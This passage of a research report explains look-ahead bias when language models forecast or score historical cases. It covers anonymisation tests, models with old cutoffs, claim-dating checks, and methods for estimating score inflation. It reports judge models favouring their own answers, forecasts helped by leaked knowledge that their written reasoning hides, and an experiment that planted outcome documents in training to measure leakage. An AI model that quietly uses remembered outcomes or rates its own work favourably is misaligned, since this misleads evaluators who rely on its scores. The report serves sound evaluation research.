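Removing identifying details from a text makes it harder for a language model to match the case to an outcome in its training data. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the names of companies and well-known products in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for the share price, then simulated trading on its answers.

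For dates within the training period, trading on the anonymous headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, because the model might have learned from its training data what the shares did next. They call the likely cause a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company distorts the reading of a particular headline. For example, a model trained on reports of a good year at Google may classify a neutral announcement as good news. Leaked knowledge can therefore lower a score's measured accuracy as well as raise it.

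However, removing names often isn't enough. Sarkar and Vafa found that GPT-4 could still name the company in 70% of earnings-call extracts after they removed its name, and in 61% after they also removed its products. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from company news, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether models could identify the person in an anonymised interview.

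Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, went further with profiles of 9,000 company founders. They removed names, employers, places and dates, replaced universities with their world rankings, gave the length of each job only as a range of years, and merged industries into 61 groups. They asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. With web search, the share identified fell from 77.0% before anonymisation to 15.1% in the final version. Without search, it fell from 17.2% to 1.3%. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reported low identification rates for stock-market data stripped of identifying details.

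| Material | Task | Result after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | Name the company | 61–70% correct |
| Company news | Choose from four companies | 62–74% correct for commercial models, against a 28% baseline |
| Interviews | Identify the person | At least one model correct for 85% |
| Founder profiles | Identify the founder | 15% correct with search, 1% without |
| Stock data | List five possible shares | 10% correct for the best of ten models |

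The tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but detailed text seems much harder to disguise than a short profile or a set of numbers, and the agency's packets are mostly detailed text. Hiding more would also remove information needed to apply the rubric. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may mean different things for a manufacturer and a technology company.

Anonymisation can also change the sample. Chen and colleagues dropped founders whom models had identified at least twice. In small trials, models were about three times as likely to identify successful founders as unsuccessful ones, so this rule probably removed a larger share of the successful founders. This difference also means that recognising a founder is a clue to the outcome.

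The agency should test its edited packets on the model that will do the scoring. In a separate conversation for each packet, the analysts can ask the model to name the project, then to pick it from a list of four similar ones. If it picks correctly much more than a quarter of the time, the editing has not hidden the projects well enough. A result near a quarter is reassuring but doesn't prove the editing worked, because the model might associate a type of project with failure even if it can't identify the specific project.

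### Models trained only on older text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the as-of date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan and Tang trained twelve models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. These models are less capable and much smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) each, compared with 70 billion for the version of Llama 3.3 that Gao and colleagues used. They did better than another model of similar size on three standard tests, but that doesn't show that they could apply a rubric to a long project file.

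Larger models with old cutoffs are available commercially. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared three of them, all with a January 2020 cutoff, to three ordinary models. Each model managed a simulated portfolio of five large technology shares, first for six months of 2021 and then for the second half of 2024. The ordinary models' training text covered the first period but little or none of the second.

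Benhenda measured how far each model's return exceeded the return from holding the shares. For the ordinary models, this figure fell by 15 to 22 percentage points between the two periods. For the models with the old cutoff, it rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

The pattern is consistent with the models remembering outcomes, but two periods and five shares are very little evidence. The results of simple trading rules, which can't remember outcomes, also changed a lot between the periods, from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 10. Outsiders can't inspect the commercial models' training text.

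Text that ends before the test period can still carry survivorship bias. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old news that covers only companies still in business today, which would make a model too optimistic about small companies.

How researchers use a model may also matter. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) used models only to turn text into lists of numbers for another program to analyse. In its cleanest test, it found no evidence that knowledge of later events had improved returns.

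### A statistical test for remembered outcomes

Gao and colleagues turned the question they had asked about Kodak into a general test. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option, and give it no news. They measure recall by adding the probabilities of "up" and "down". If the model gives "up" 0.6, "down" 0.1 and "unknown" 0.3, recall is 0.7.

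Next, they ask the model for a forecast based on a headline and fit this equation across all the cases:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × recall + *d* × (forecast × recall)

If *d* is positive, the forecasts are more accurate for dates whose outcomes the model seems to remember, which suggests that memory is helping.

For headlines and next-day share returns, *d* was clearly positive. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. For forecasts of company investment from earnings calls, the link strengthened by about 12%, and the result was barely significant. Right after the training cutoff of December 2023, average recall dropped almost to zero and *d* was no longer significant.

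Well-known companies might be easier to remember and easier to forecast, which would also make *d* positive. The result after the cutoff counts against this explanation, but the later sample was short, so the test could have missed a real effect. The test takes little computing and no retraining, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every developer provides. It also only detects the problem and does not correct it.

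With 40 projects, the agency has too few cases to estimate *d* reliably. It can still ask the model the recall question about each project, using the project's real name and allowing "unknown" as an answer. For example, it can ask whether the agency cancelled the project before 2022. If the model confidently gives the right answer for many projects, the analysts shouldn't use it to score packets in which it can recognise them.

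### Checking the date of every claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to remove leaks from a model's reasoning as it makes a forecast. Their system, TimeSPEC, works as follows:

1. A model searches for material dated before the as-of date and writes a forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one first became public. If a claim says only "2023", the checker treats it as dating from 31 December 2023.
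3. If any claims are too late, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which the checker also reviews.
4. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

The researchers measure how much each claim moves the forecast by rerunning the model with different combinations of claims. Leakage is the share of this influence that comes from claims with later information. On 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs, ordinary date-filtered search gave leakage of 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7% for three models. TimeSPEC reduced these figures to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%. Accuracy, measured as 100% minus the Brier score, fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

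The main weakness is that the checker can examine only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later information even when the written reasoning contains none. TimeSPEC's last step also depends on the model using only the approved claims, so it too relies on an instruction to ignore what the model learned in training. The method is still useful for catching leaks from search results and for showing which claims mattered most.

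### Using only events after the model's release

Paleka and colleagues treat a model's release date as a strict limit on what it can know, because it can't have learned from text written later. This holds as long as the model has no web access and nobody has since updated it or its standing instructions. Starting the test period a few months after the model's stated training cutoff is a weaker alternative. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also considers testing on fresh events a stronger control than trying to infer from a model's behaviour what it has memorised.

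Testing a model only on events after its release leaves few cases, especially for the newest models. A fair comparison of several models can use only events after the last one's release. Dehkordi and colleagues had no such events, because all their models came out after their data ended in July 2026. They have planned another test on news from 22 October 2026 onwards. Many studies don't report even the simpler precaution of splitting their data in a way that respects time order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading systems that use language models, and only 50 reported doing so.

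This guard doesn't work for a backtest of the agency's 2018 projects, because most of their outcomes were public before today's models existed. The agency can use it in its forward test of projects now under way.

### Models as a panel of scorers

Using several models may not remove look-ahead bias, because they are often trained on similar text and may all have memorized the same outcomes.

Language models also make similar mistakes to each other on tasks that don't involve the past. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers but were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main test, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote in the main test and better in two others. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine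 independent judges who agreed would be almost certain to be right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or styles of instruction did not remove the errors they shared. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training made partly different mistakes, but their errors were more similar than those of unrelated models. Choosing models from different developers may help a little, but it does not replace human scorers.

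Models can also favour their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral models did not. According to *UDA* (2025), the bias on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than other models ranked them. Removing the rubric did not weaken this bias, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work that found family preference in scoring with a rubric, so a detailed rubric may not prevent it. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that its judges favoured models from their own families.

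People wrote the agency's 2018 documents, so this bias shouldn't affect how a model scores the originals. It could affect the scores if a model summarises the packets before another model from the same family scores them, or if a model grades forecasts that its own family produced. In both situations, the agency should use a different family for scoring and have people score a random sample of the cases without seeing the model's scores.

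## Estimating how much leaked knowledge raised a score

The agency can't work out how far to mark down a model's result just from evidence that the model has read about some outcomes. The recall test from Gao and colleagues, for example, can show that memory is helping a model's forecasts, but not how many points it added. Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to measure that amount, which they call inflation, in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

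### The before-and-after check

Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later questions, they conclude that it had memorised some of the earlier answers.

Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of check on five leading models that should all have passed it. From the forecasting-site questions collected by ForecastBench, they kept only those settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and compared its Brier score with that of the crowd's forecast at the time. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which an auditor would have taken for leakage.

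The likely reason is that a model legitimately has more information about the period around its cutoff. Training text that ends in December describes the world well in January but is out of date by June. Zhang and Stadie call this recency.

The stated cutoffs could also have been wrong, so Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over the same few months of 2026. The gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. If one model's training had run well past its stated cutoff, its gap should have stood out. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the shorter period has fewer questions and the results are still compatible with gaps of about 0.05. A change in the mix of questions may also have contributed to the original gaps.

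The check can also miss leaked knowledge. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 difficult questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, so the check gave no sign of memorisation. When the researchers instead asked models to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three others tested on an earlier collection of papers. These drops are small, and recency could explain part of them. But whether a drop appeared depended on how the questions were written, so a flat result doesn't show that a model never saw the material.

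### Why scores alone can't separate memory from skill

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate skill, recency and leakage, however many questions the testers use. For questions settled before the cutoff,

measured Brier score = honest Brier score − inflation

The honest score is what the model would have got from legitimate information alone, but testers see only the measured score. A measured score of 0.15 could reflect an honest score of 0.15 with no leakage, 0.20 that leakage improved by 0.05, or 0.25 that leakage improved by 0.10. Scores from after the cutoff measure the model's honest accuracy in that period, but its honest accuracy may have been different earlier because of recency.

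The proof assumes only that leakage does no harm on average and that there is none after the cutoff. Under those assumptions, the inflation in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.85, because the worst possible Brier score is 1. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range. Few people would believe that a model without leaked knowledge could score 1, which means being certain and wrong every time. If we assume that it would do no worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which scores 0.25, the inflation is at most 0.10. But the scores can't confirm that assumption, and an inflation of 0.10 would account for all of the model's apparent skill.

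Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) had already proved a related result about individual forecasts in *The Memorization Problem*. If a model was trained on text from after the as-of date, we cannot tell from its forecast what it would have answered had its training stopped at that date. Suppose a model, told to use only what people knew in 2007, predicts a recession in 2008. A version trained only on text up to 2007 might or might not have predicted one too. A wrong answer is no more informative, because the model may know what happened and be imitating the forecasts of the time.

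To test how much a model can recall, they asked GPT-4o for the US unemployment rate in each month from 1990 to September 2023, just before its cutoff, with no other information. Its answers were off by an average of only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.26 points over the next 17 months. But a recall test that finds nothing doesn't rule out leaked knowledge, because a different prompt might still bring out the answer.

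Lopez-Lira and colleagues also criticise researchers who run their main test on old data and add a few recent questions as a check. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a large set of old questions but would be right only 60% of the time without leaked knowledge. With 50 questions from after the cutoff, the standard error is about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 7 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the 10-point gap only about 42% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 150 questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that if researchers have enough recent questions for a useful check, they should use those questions as the main test.

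They conclude that testers should use data from after the cutoff or models trained only on older text. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, is more optimistic and argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. Zhang and Stadie also think backtests are worth keeping, as long as testers add a reference from outside the scores. Their view is consistent with Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof, which is about using a model's outputs alone to recover the answers it would have given without leaked knowledge. Zhang and Stadie try to estimate only the average inflation, and they need further assumptions to do it.

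### How a partial leak changes the Brier score

A model may have only a faint memory of an outcome, which moves its forecast part of the way to the right answer. Zhang and Stadie write *w* for the share of the distance it moves, so that

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls to (1 − *w*)² times its honest value. The difference is the inflation:

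inflation = honest Brier score × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model without leaked knowledge would have given a probability of 0.30 to an event that happened. Its Brier score would have been 0.7², or 0.49. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 1, which is 0.65, and the Brier score falls to 0.35², or 0.1225. Moving halfway therefore produces 75% of the gain the model would get from knowing the answer for certain.

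| *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The formula also implies that most of the inflation comes from surprising outcomes. If a forecast made without leaked knowledge gives a probability of 0.90 to an event that happened, its Brier score is already 0.01, so knowing the outcome can improve the score by at most 0.01.

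A simple leakage rate can therefore mislead. Alongside TimeSPEC, Zhang and colleagues developed a measure of the share of a forecast's reasoning that rests on later information. It rarely raises false alarms when models work without web search. On 827 questions settled after all three models' cutoffs, it averaged 0.2% to 0.6%. But a model could base half its reasoning on a leaked report of something everyone expected and gain almost no accuracy.

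The formula assumes that leaked knowledge never pushes a forecast away from the truth, but Glasserman and Lin found signs that general knowledge of a company can distort a model's reading of the news. The extra reward for a partial leak is specific to the Brier score. If the measure is the share of coding problems solved, for example, a model that remembers half the solutions gets half the possible gain.

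### Two ways to estimate the inflation

The first method, regression discontinuity, measures any sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.14 on questions settled just before the cutoff and 0.19 on those settled just after. If its accuracy without leaked knowledge of outcomes would change smoothly over time, and that knowledge stops at the cutoff, then the leak improved its score by 0.05 just before the cutoff.

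A wrong cutoff date would blur the jump. So would thin coverage of the last few weeks before the cutoff, because journalists and websites hadn't yet written much about those outcomes. Some questions settled just after the cutoff, such as an election with one-sided polls, were practically decided before it, so a model can answer them from legitimate knowledge. A small jump therefore doesn't rule out a large leak. The jump also doesn't measure inflation on much older questions, unless the testers can work out how the model's accuracy without leaked knowledge would have changed over that period.

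The second method, difference-in-differences, compares the model with a clean one, whose training ended before any of the test questions were settled. Here is an invented example:

| Brier score | Before the first model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean model | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The clean model can't have memorised anything, so its change of 0.03 must come from recency or from harder questions. If accuracy without leakage changes by the same amount in both models, the other 0.03 of the suspect model's change is inflation. The leakage-adjusted Brier score is then 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. If higher scores are better on a measure, testers subtract the inflation instead.

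The two models' accuracy has to change over time in the same way, though one model can be more accurate than the other. A weak model may have learned so little about current events that it shows no recency effect. Comparing a strong model with it would count the strong model's recency effect as leakage. A mismatch in the other direction would hide a real leak. Testers can compare the two models' trends over a period when neither has leaked knowledge, but they can't check that the trends still match in the period being tested, because one of the models may have memorised the answers.

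Zhang and Stadie also asked each question in several wordings and looked for a statistical pattern that partial memory should leave in the forecasts. This test can detect a leak but not measure it, and it misses answers that a model has memorised completely. On real data, the result depended on how they corrected for the model's overconfidence, so they don't rely on the test.

### A test with planted answers

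To test the methods, Zhang and Stadie created a leak of known size. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions into the text. The original model didn't answer any of these questions both confidently and correctly. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it learned just as much about recent events. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

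With no documents about a question, the two copies did equally well on it. One document improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 over the second's, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. As the formula predicts, the gain was largest on the questions where the second copy made the largest errors. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 for the fifth of questions with the smallest errors and 0.128 for the fifth with the largest. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of the ten groups that Zhang and Stadie checked. It predicted too much inflation for the hardest questions, where the model seems to have made less use of the documents.

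The method based on a jump also found the leak. The copy that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the planted cutoff, while the other copy's was 0.012, small enough to be chance. But the average inflation across the 988 questions was only 0.024, less than half the size of the larger jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy learned to lean towards "no" in general. This did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff but made them worse afterwards, when 36% of the answers were "yes". A jump can therefore show that training on outcomes changed the scores, but subtracting the whole jump from a model's result could overcorrect it badly.

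The experiment covers one model, and further training on a concentrated set of documents may work differently from a model's original training. Zhang and Stadie therefore also reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose developers had put test questions and answers into the original training text a known number of times. Sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Hubble's questions have no dates, so the reanalysis supports the link between exposure and inflated scores but can't test the effect of recency.

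### Results for models in use

The table shows the main results for models that companies have released. The last column gives the smallest inflation that each test would detect 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Models tested | Estimated inflation | Smallest effect usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff, compared with two newer models | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to 0.034, none significant | 0.053 to 0.111 |
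| Change over time, compared with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to 0.020, none significantly positive | 0.046 to 0.098 |
| Jump at the cutoff, compared with forecasts made at the time | GPT-5.5 | 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) | – |

The results in the first two rows don't rule out leaked knowledge. In the planted test, 16 documents per question produced inflation of about 0.04, which is too small for any of these nine tests to detect reliably. For Qwen3.5, only the year of the cutoff is public, so Zhang and Stadie used a dividing date that probably falls within its training period. If the model had memorised outcomes equally well on both sides of that date, the comparison would not detect it.

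Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison model raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055. Neither figure is significant, but one would expect the estimate to rise when the comparison model is too weak.

GPT-5.5 is the only model that shows a clear sign of leaked knowledge on the forecasting questions. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, submitted before the outcomes existed. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. With other reasonable choices of questions and time window, the drop ranged from 0.061 to 0.108.

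The estimate of 0.078 is uncertain because only 60 of its questions came from before the cutoff, and tests at dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with two newer models instead of the archived forecasts, the jump was only 0.034 and not significant. Those models' training ran until January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leak. The archived forecasts are the cleaner comparison, and they make some leakage likely. But if the jump overstates the inflation as much as it did in the planted test, the true figure could be less than half of 0.078.

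The same method gave clear results on coding problems from dated programming contests, where other researchers had already documented leakage. The success rate had a jump of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested. With newer models, though, the method produced a significant jump of 11.9 points in the wrong direction for GPT-5, probably because the comparison models' accuracy had changed differently over time.

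Zhang and Stadie also tried to extend the coding results from the cutoff to all older problems. The correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 points, depending on how they modelled the change over time. They therefore limit their claims about released models to the period around the cutoff and don't publish adjusted scores for those models.

The agency can't use either method on its own backtest, because few if any of its 40 projects ended after a current model's cutoff. If it suspects a leak, it will have to rely on blinded human scorers or a forward test.

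### What might carry over to human scorers

None of these researchers tested people, so applying their results to human scorers is inference. Still, the argument that scores alone can't show how much leaked knowledge raised them seems to apply to people too. If an analyst who knows that a project failed gives it 8 points, the score may reflect a careful reading of the file or knowledge of the outcome, and scoring more projects in the same way wouldn't show which.

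Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what happened next. The agency could ask this about each rubric item to find the ones that most need blinded scorers.

The formula could apply to people who give probabilities, but it doesn't apply directly to rubric points or the AUC. In Fischhoff's experiment, reading that the British had won raised the average probability people gave to a British victory from 34% to 57%, about 35% of the distance to certainty. A forecaster who moved from 34% to 57% would improve their Brier score from 0.44 to 0.18, 58% of the gain they would get from knowing the answer for certain.

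If the same pattern holds for people, the inflation should be greatest for projects that looked healthy in their files but failed, and for those that looked doomed but survived. The agency could check these first when it compares its analysts' scores with blinded ones. It would need one set of blinded scores to identify the surprising projects and a separate set for the comparison. Otherwise it would tend to pick projects that the blinded scorers had misjudged by chance, which would exaggerate the difference.

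Looking for a jump at a cutoff probably wouldn't work with human scorers, because people don't stop learning about projects on a single date. The comparison with a clean model carries over much better, in the form of blinded re-scoring. It can be more reliable with people than with models because the agency can decide at random which scorers learn the outcomes, whereas Zhang and Stadie had to find an existing model that happened to be similar.
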